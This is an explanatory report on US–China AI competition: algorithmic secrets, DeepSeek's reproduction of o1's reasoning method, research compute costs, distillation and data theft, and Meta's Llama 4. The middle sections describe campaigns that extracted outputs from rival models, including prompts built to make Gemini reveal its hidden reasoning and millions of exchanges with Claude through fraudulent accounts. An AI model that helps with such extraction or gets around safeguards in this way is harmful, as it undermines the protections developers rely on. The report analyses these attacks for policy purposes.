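### The claim that secrets outweigh clusters

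Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest version of this argument in 2024. He wrote that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster ten or 100 times larger, and that American laboratories guarded them so badly that China would soon have them. At 15-fold yearly growth, the leaders would make a tenfold gain in ten months and a hundredfold gain in 20.

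The argument has four premises:

1. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and better ways of using a trained model add to that, so the gains soon exceed tenfold.
2. Nearly all of this progress now happens inside a few American companies, which have stopped publishing. Their methods will therefore pull years ahead of everyone else's.
3. Developers are running out of text to train on. A follower with plenty of chips will get stuck unless it learns the next method, which will probably involve reinforcement learning or text that models write.
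4. Companies can keep such a method secret, because only dozens of people need the details. Trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could explain in an hour.

How large the advantage gets depends on how long the secrets last. If a leader's algorithms improve by a factor *a* every year and each improvement stays private for *T* years, the leader is ahead by whatever it found in the last *T* years:

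**lead from secrets = aᵀ**

With a threefold yearly gain, a tenfold lead requires secrets that last 2.1 years, and a hundredfold lead requires secrets that last 4.2 years. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is a tenfold yearly gain. That would shorten the times to one and two years.

If the United States had 16 times China's computing power and algorithms ten times as efficient, Chinese developers would be about 22 months behind, but most estimates put them three to nine months behind. Aschenbrenner would attribute the shorter lag to stolen secrets. Independent discovery could also explain it, so the lag alone doesn't show whether secrets were stolen.

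In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that people trying to steal them "may be succeeding" (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million rents about 23,000 GPUs for 90 days. A secret's value depends on how much its holder spends on training. A method that doubles the effective compute of a training run is worth $100 million to a company that spends $100 million on a run, because it gets the result of a $200 million run. The same method would have been worth about $5.6 million to DeepSeek, which spent about that much on its V3 run.

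Two months earlier, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei had estimated that every frontier company regularly finds secrets with multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of about 2x, and occasionally finds one of about 10x. A 1.2x gain equals less than a month of the leaders' progress, and a thief who wanted a tenfold gain would need one of the rare 10x secrets or about 13 of the 1.2x ones.

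In the talk, Amodei called export controls on chips the most important policy for American national security, and he does not conclude that secrets outweigh chips. His reason, given in the essay, is that companies spend the savings from a better method on smarter models instead of buying fewer chips. A stolen method therefore makes each chip more valuable to the thief and a shortage of chips more harmful. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and would gain from such controls, but his reasoning holds regardless, because the gains from better methods and more chips multiply.

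### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as a likely next method, and OpenAI confirmed his guess within months when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The model works through a problem step by step in a long chain of thought before it answers.

The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), contained two facts very useful to a rival. OpenAI had taught o1 to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chains of thought, and o1's results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

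OpenAI withheld almost everything an engineer would need to reproduce o1, including the algorithm, the training problems, the exact reward, the model's size and the compute used. It published a few sample chains of thought, but users of the product saw only summaries. OpenAI cited "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons for hiding the full chains. The software developer Simon Willison took that to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train on o1's reasoning (Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

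### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, and published its short training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with V3 after pre-training but before any post-training, and asked it questions in mathematics, programming and logic that have checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A simple program rewarded it for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and separately for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. The content of the reasoning was not graded.

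DeepSeek then adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. How strongly each attempt counts depends on how it did against the other 15:

**advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 attempts) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards**

Suppose 4 attempts are right and earn 1, and 12 are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. DeepSeek's researchers had developed this procedure, called group relative policy optimisation, earlier in 2024 as a version of a standard method that needs less computation.

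The starting model matters so much under this formula because if all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. Epoch AI concluded soon after the release that most of the difficulty was having a base model as good as V3.

Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts, and its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although no one had shown it an example of careful reasoning. Scores jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt after about 8,200 steps.

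The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and then applied more reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek used that model to produce about 600,000 correct worked solutions and added about 200,000 other examples. It then trained the base model on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

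| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is about 5% of what V3's training took. It excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which used a smaller model with 30 billion parameters and a different type of GPU. Before DeepSeek published these figures, Epoch AI had estimated the reinforcement learning at roughly $1 million and 6 × 10²³ operations. That was too high, since R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours could not have produced that many operations even at full speed. Epoch AI had guessed that the model wrote over 65,000 attempts per step, but the real number was 512.

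### A tenth of o1's compute

R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming and fell short elsewhere. DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1, and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from China.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
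| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Aider Polyglot (practical coding) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

On the last test, R1 gained little over V3 and stayed far behind o1. A model learns most of its facts in pre-training, so the gap probably reflects a difference between the base models. DeepSeek quickly reproduced the reasoning method but not the advantage of a bigger or better base model.

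Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for reinforcement learning. If it is right, DeepSeek needed a tenth of the compute. Hardly any of that difference came from a better way to teach reasoning, since nearly all of R1's compute went into V3. GPT-4o came out seven months before V3, and if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, ordinary progress would have halved the compute needed. DeepSeek's engineering may account for the rest, or the estimate for o1 may be too high.

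R1 is evidence of how long a secret lasts only if DeepSeek worked out the method itself. OpenAI researchers suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. During peer review at *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though V3 had been trained on web pages that contain AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, could not be completely sure, but other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested to him that the recipe is probably good enough without such examples (Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). Those attempts are fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's outputs.

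### What it is worth to know that something works

DeepSeek did learn from OpenAI that the method worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had shown it was possible. Until September 2024, a company with few chips that tried large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought risked spending months on a method that didn't work. Afterwards, it could commit its best people and chips to the method and keep going if the first attempts disappointed.

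Several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth, without confirmation, that Anthropic did so within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. That would be plausible only for a company that already had most of what it needed. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was longer than the time from announcement to copy.

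An earlier replication effort, in biology, took longer and was less successful. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but gave only a rough account of its design. Seven months later a small academic team released a rival, RoseTTAFold, which used about half the compute and scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Knowing that a solution existed, and roughly how it was designed, got the team most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

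OpenAI had the recipe behind o1 to itself for about four months after the announcement. A competitor who stole it on announcement day would have saved at most those four months. One who learned a year before the announcement that the method worked could have saved more than a year. An algorithmic secret seems to be most useful while outsiders don't know it exists.

If every algorithmic secret lasted 130 days, the formula would put the leaders about 1.5x ahead at a threefold yearly gain, or 2.3x at a tenfold one, far less than 10x or 100x. But progress comes in jumps, and reasoning was a large one. On some tests it was worth as much as ten times the pre-training compute, so for those four months the gap on such tests was far bigger than 1.5x.

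### What a thief saves

R1's published costs cover the runs that worked. Someone who steals the method also avoids the search for it, so the saving depends on how much compute that search takes. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and added up the compute used to train all the models for each original paper.

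Algorithmic improvements can take little computation to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on a single machine with eight GPUs. An H100 at 30% utilisation would repeat them in about 37 hours, for about $75. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no operations, because they compute the same result faster and need only a short test. Some of these nine still required a large cluster. ZeRO, which divides the weights and the stored numbers used to update them among many chips, needed hardware about 50 times as fast as one H100.

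Among algorithmic improvements that needed substantial compute, the amount needed to discover one rose 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used rose 2.1-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, or about $2 million of compute at $2 per GPU-hour. The leaders' training runs have grown faster, about fivefold a year, so by this measure discoveries are taking less compute relative to the models they improve.

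Barnett also asked how many of the improvements researchers could have made under a legal limit on compute. Either a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out about half. These estimates overstate the effect, because researchers could adapt by running smaller tests. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough chips for it.

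However, the study counts only the experiments in successful papers. It leaves out failed ideas, the earlier work a paper builds on, and later tests that confirm a method at full scale, which often cost much more. It also excludes post-training and anything closed companies never published. If one idea in 20 works, finding it costs closer to 20 times the figure in the paper, and someone who steals only the successful idea avoids the cost of the 19 failures.

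Company accounts give a better idea of the whole cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the runs that produced their released models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share for final runs |
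|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, text generated for training, and models that the companies never released. If stolen documents let the two Chinese companies skip half of that spending and put the money into final runs, MiniMax's final runs would grow 2.7-fold and Zhipu's 4.6-fold, equivalent to about four and seven months of the leaders' progress, respectively. Knowing what not to try could be worth more than most single multipliers.

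Epoch AI takes such low shares of spending on final training runs as a sign that copying does not remove the need for experiments, even for companies with access to published papers, open models and the leaders' products. Followers should be able to spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, and MiniMax appears to. But MiniMax's estimate depends heavily on its video models, and without them its share falls to about 12%, the same as Zhipu's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies and has wide margins of error.

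Two explanations fit the spending figures. Most experiments may be too specific to a company's own data, chips and model for any document to replace them. Or public sources may report successes but rarely failures, in which case stolen internal records would help much more than papers do.

### The messages taken from OpenAI

The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communications yielded records of this kind. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board that year, described the incident to the Senate in April 2026 as a theft of algorithmic secrets. She did not identify the attacker or say that anyone had used the information, and there is no public evidence that a rival trained a better model with it.

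The release dates also don't suggest that a Chinese company used the messages. If the messages had revealed how to train a reasoning model, a Chinese company that received them could have built one in 2023 or 2024, before OpenAI announced o1. No Chinese company publicly did so, and R1 came four months after the announcement. This is weak evidence, because the messages may have contained nothing about reasoning, or the intruder may have had no connection with a developer.

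The lack of public evidence of theft is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for a chip process. Samsung's recipe contained notation that only Samsung used, so investigators could recognise it at CXMT. An instruction to reward only the final answer leaves no such trace, because a laboratory's code and papers would be similar whether it heard the instruction from a spy or worked it out. Some followers may have used stolen algorithmic secrets without anyone outside noticing.

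Training data can stay secret longer than a training method. A researcher can work out a method by thinking and testing, but has to pay experts to write their examples again. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI developers. Toner expects much of the stolen material would be useful for training advanced models. She also warns against assuming Chinese progress rests only on theft, and describes China's researchers as innovative.

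### Reasons the next secret may last longer

Amodei argues in his essay that R1 followed o1 so quickly because reasoning models were new. Spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reinforcement learning still brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could match the leader cheaply. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly, as companies raised spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. The next method might need a large budget from the start.

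DeepSeek was a sizable company by these standards too. Amodei cites a report, which he could not confirm, that it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion. That would be within a factor of two or three of the number the big American developers had. A country without such a company could not have reproduced o1 in four months, even if it had known the method.

Two years later, there is little sign that the leaders have pulled away, and the British government's measurements showed China's lag shrinking in the year to July. But Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu, thinks the gap may be widening. The comparison is also unclear because followers could train on the leaders' outputs and rent American chips abroad. The prediction may still come true if both become harder.

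R1 may also be unrepresentative because we can count only the secrets that rivals have reproduced. The leading companies may have kept several multipliers secret for years. If so, their models would perform better than their compute predicts. The study of 809 models found such an advantage at some companies but could not measure it reliably for OpenAI or Anthropic.

The leaders also publish less than they used to. Researchers elsewhere had published 12 of the 17 improvements in Barnett's list that DeepSeek used for V3. If such papers stop appearing, followers will have to make more discoveries themselves. Some followers are becoming more secretive as well. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.

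A method stops being secret once one other lab rediscovers it and publishes it. OpenAI published no recipe for o1, but that stopped mattering once DeepSeek published its recipe for R1. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, said that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. DeepSeek had commercial reasons to publish, including attention and goodwill among developers, but those may weaken as it gets closer to the frontier. If a lab rediscovered the leaders' next method and didn't publish it, only that lab would catch up.

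AI systems that do research could make both chips and secrets more valuable. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but had not yet changed the competition, and expected it to do so within a few years. These systems run on chips and need more chips for their experiments. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival could run roughly ten times as many of them, and its lead could grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

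With faster research, a leader would also hold more secrets at any one time. If algorithms improved 100-fold a year, secrets that last 130 days would give the leader about a 5x advantage, compared with 1.5x today. But followers would have AI researchers too, which might rediscover a method in weeks. A stolen secret would be worth more on the day of the theft but lose its value sooner, so only a follower with enough spare chips to start training at once would gain much from it.

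## Training on a rival's outputs: the distillation campaigns reported in 2026

A country trying to catch up needs data as well as chips and know-how, and the leading developers' own models have become one of the best sources. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which anyone who can query the stronger model can collect. In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that other developers were distilling their models without permission. In September three American security agencies called this practice the core of Chinese companies' strategy. Investigators could count the requests, but it is harder to establish how much the requests helped the companies behind them.

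### How answers become training data

Toner traces the method to a 2015 paper by Google researchers, who used a large model (the teacher) to train a smaller one (the student). In this original form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives one word a 60% chance of coming next, another word 30%, and all the others 10% between them. Training changes the student's weights to reduce

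**loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)**

added up over every possible next word. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Customers of a commercial model normally see only the text it writes, so a rival has to train its own model to predict each word of that text, as it would with any other training data. The rival's model would learn more from each answer if it could also see the probabilities the commercial model gave to every possible next word. Even so, a few thousand good answers can teach a model more about solving problems than the same amount of ordinary web text.

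A developer can also use the stronger model to write reinforcement learning problems, or to grade the developer's own model on tasks that no simple program can check. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese developers used Claude in all these ways. The table shows what such outputs can and cannot replace.

| Stage | What a rival's model can supply | What the follower still needs |
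|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A tiny share of the text | Trillions of words and most of the chips |
| Training on examples | Worked answers, sometimes with the reasoning | A base model good enough to learn from them |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems, tests and grades | Software to run the attempts, and chips for millions of them |

Toner concludes that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that a distilled model usually still needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many kinds of tasks.

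Distillation can use small amounts of text. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to companies short of chips because the team pays for a hard question once and can reuse the answer in training.

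Distillation is legal, and leading AI companies use it on their own models. Google, for example, distills its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about training a competing model on another company's outputs, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of use.

### What the American companies reported

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. Google shows customers only a summary of that reasoning, as OpenAI does with o1. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world.

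The same day, OpenAI sent the House of Representatives' committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation (The News International, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed in early 2025 that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on ChatGPT (FDD, *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property*, 2026).

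Anthropic gave the most detailed account, reporting on 23 February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, mostly on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

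The counts grew quickly after that. The table combines the February figures with those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). A dash means Anthropic gave no figure.

| Developer | Reported in February | Reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
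| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | – |

In June, Anthropic had told two senators that Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June through about 25,000 accounts (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). The September figure is five times as large and covers a partly overlapping period. Either the campaign grew very fast or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

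The number of exchanges is a rough measure of how much training data a company gained. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used some exchanges to serve their own customers, passing their requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges to train on. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

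On 30 September, OpenAI reported another campaign, which it had first seen in July. The operators tried to obtain its models' hidden reasoning through ordinary conversations, without breaching a database or breaking encryption (OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*). OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

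The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February claims when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. VOA reported that Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to the model's design, not distillation. DeepSeek's researchers had earlier denied training R1 on reasoning written by OpenAI's models.

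### Washington's response

In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation. He warned that their products could seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reported. In a memorandum on 5 June, the president told agencies to work with companies on protecting their models, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, The Straits Times reported. The regulators defended it as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete promise.

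On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction the companies and add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The next day Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse a normal development method with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips to companies on both sides of the dispute, and Meta used distillation to train its Muse Glimmer model, released in August.

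On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

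Some of the agencies' dates are wrong. They say DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the stated period would still be too early.

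China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and accused Washington of "double standards", since American companies distil too. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)). Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

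American companies have lobbied instead of suing. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough for a lawsuit. Trade secret law is hard to apply because it allows people to study a product they have bought, and a model's answers are the product. Opening accounts under false identities could still count as an improper way to obtain a trade secret. Toner adds that a company might be acquiring a trade secret improperly if distillation let it recreate a competitor's training data.

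### What distilling R1 did for smaller models

DeepSeek itself ran the most useful public experiment on distillation. It trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, the same set it had used in training R1. Epoch AI classes this as strict distillation, which trains on the teacher model's probabilities, but DeepSeek describes training on written examples, which an outside customer could collect.

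| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Scores fall as the models shrink, but much faster on some tests than on others. The 7B model needs about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as R1's base model. It keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH and about 70% of it on the other two tests. The 1.5B model gets 34% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

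Epoch AI also compared the distilled models with ordinary ones. An ordinary model would need several times as much pre-training to match their scores on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude more to match them on MATH. MATH problems mostly require a method, which examples can demonstrate, while GPQA also requires facts, which a model picks up mainly in pre-training.

Converting scores to compute also exaggerates gains on a single test. By the MIT study's equation, raising a score from 50% to 80% is equivalent to using about 57 times more compute, or more than 900 times by its fit to the larger models alone. If scores on a test rise slowly with compute, a modest improvement from distillation converts to a very large increase in compute, even though the model's other abilities have not improved to match. Developers also have a reason to distil the skills that popular tests measure.

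For a fairer estimate, Epoch AI looked for models that keep about 95% of the original model's performance across many kinds of tests. Even the 32B Qwen model fails that standard on AIME and GPQA. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the mini models are worse at recalling facts.

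### From tokens to months

The 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 come to 4 billion tokens, at about 5,000 tokens each. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. Lambert thinks that amount, 25 times what DeepSeek used, could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But it is only 0.3% of the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V4's training text, far too little to replace pre-training.

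The tokens would also have been cheap. At an assumed average price of $5 per million, 100 billion tokens would cost $500,000, while MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year. If Alibaba's exchanges were equally long, it collected about 1.5 trillion tokens, which would cost $7.5 million.

Epoch AI guesses that the gain from distillation is several-fold but less than tenfold. At the leaders' pace, a threefold gain is worth about five months and a fivefold gain about seven. The Institute for Progress's estimate of half a 13-month lead, or 6.5 months, implies a gain of about 4.3-fold.

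Distillation alone could therefore account for the nearly fourfold gap that Chinese developers close by means other than their own chips. But published methods and good engineering must also contribute, so the gain from distillation is probably at or below the low end of these estimates.

### The data stolen from Mercor

A follower can also steal training data outright. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of it from the supplier Mercor. Toner did not tell the Senate who they were or whether any developer had trained on the data.

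Four terabytes of plain text would be about a trillion tokens, ten times the number MiniMax is estimated to have collected. There is probably much less useful text than that, because a company that hires people to produce training data also holds recordings, images and personal records.

Such data can be more useful per token than a rival model's answers, because a model that only imitates another inherits its mistakes, while experts can write problems that the best models still fail. The files may also reveal which skills the leading developers are paying to improve. But ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers can buy the same kind of data for less than American ones can, so the theft may have saved them only some money and a few months.

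### Does distillation explain China's progress?

An American official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks that distillation clearly helps, but that other factors, both legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much.

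She testified in April, before Anthropic reported that Alibaba alone had made nine times as many exchanges as all three companies in the February report. The later figures strengthen the case that distillation matters, especially as Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it doesn't say how large the gains were. Anthropic also has an interest in this conclusion, because it supports export controls and argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as a sign that the controls have failed.

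DeepSeek's timeline supports Toner's argument. The company released V4, which it judged only months behind the frontier, in April 2026, three months before the largest DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic has reported. The 150,000 exchanges reported in February would total about 1.5 billion tokens at the length Epoch AI assumes, less than half of what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. This evidence covers only Claude, and DeepSeek may have collected far more from OpenAI's models.

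The two sides in the argument over Kimi K3 are partly talking about different stages of training. The American agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, the month before Moonshot unveiled K3. That left enough time for some post-training but not for pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot credits a better design, which would mostly affect pre-training, so both accounts could be true.

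Anthropic's claim that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips is weaker, because running 100 billion tokens once through a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2.5 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the operations used to train V3. Followers need advanced chips mainly to train the base model, without which the rival's answers are of little use.

Heavy copying may also do long-term harm. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Likewise, East German industries that received more stolen information filed fewer patents.

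### Why outputs and documents are different risks

Distillation can begin only once the follower has some way to use the finished model, while a stolen document can reveal a method a year before any product uses it. A company can therefore prevent distillation by keeping a model to itself or limiting it to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against that model by September. But a company that doesn't sell its best model gives up revenue that would help pay for the next one, and its internal documents can still be stolen.

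A model's outputs are much easier to use than documents. The files that Linwei Ding copied were of little use without a cluster and a skilled team, while saved answers are ready to train on after some cleaning. But the answers don't show how the developer trained its model, so they don't help a follower train the next, larger model more efficiently.

Developers can also get know-how directly from a model that writes code well. This is now an easier way to get some answers that might once have come from a stolen design document. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and research new model designs, and the American agencies say MiniMax used it for internal software development.

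Tighter safeguards are beginning to test how much followers depend on rivals' outputs. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, one person told Reuters (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). That month Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

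The new limits on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month, so a wider lag in 2027 will not by itself show which measure caused it. The type of delay may help identify the cause. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows post-training, and so the smaller updates between major releases, while losing rented chips mainly slows the pre-training of flagship models. Moonshot expects that without any overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

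## Chips without enough know-how: Meta's Llama 4 and the price of researchers

Moonshot and Zhipu have capable researchers but too few chips. In 2025 Meta had the opposite problem. It was one of the world's largest buyers of GPUs, but its new Llama 4 models were disappointing. Meta then spent billions of dollars on hiring, and about 15 months later it released a model that scored close to the best. The episode gives a rough idea of how long a company with plenty of money and chips takes to fix a shortage of know-how, and how much companies will pay to do it.

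### What went wrong with Llama 4

Fortune (2025) reported in January that Meta planned to end the year with more than 1.3 million GPUs and to invest $60–65 billion, up from $38–40 billion in 2024. In the post announcing the plan, which TipRanks reproduced, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg predicted that Llama 4 would become the leading model.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave Scout 13 points and Maverick 18. A year later the best models scored more than 52. Llama 4 was poorly received, and one review was titled *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*.

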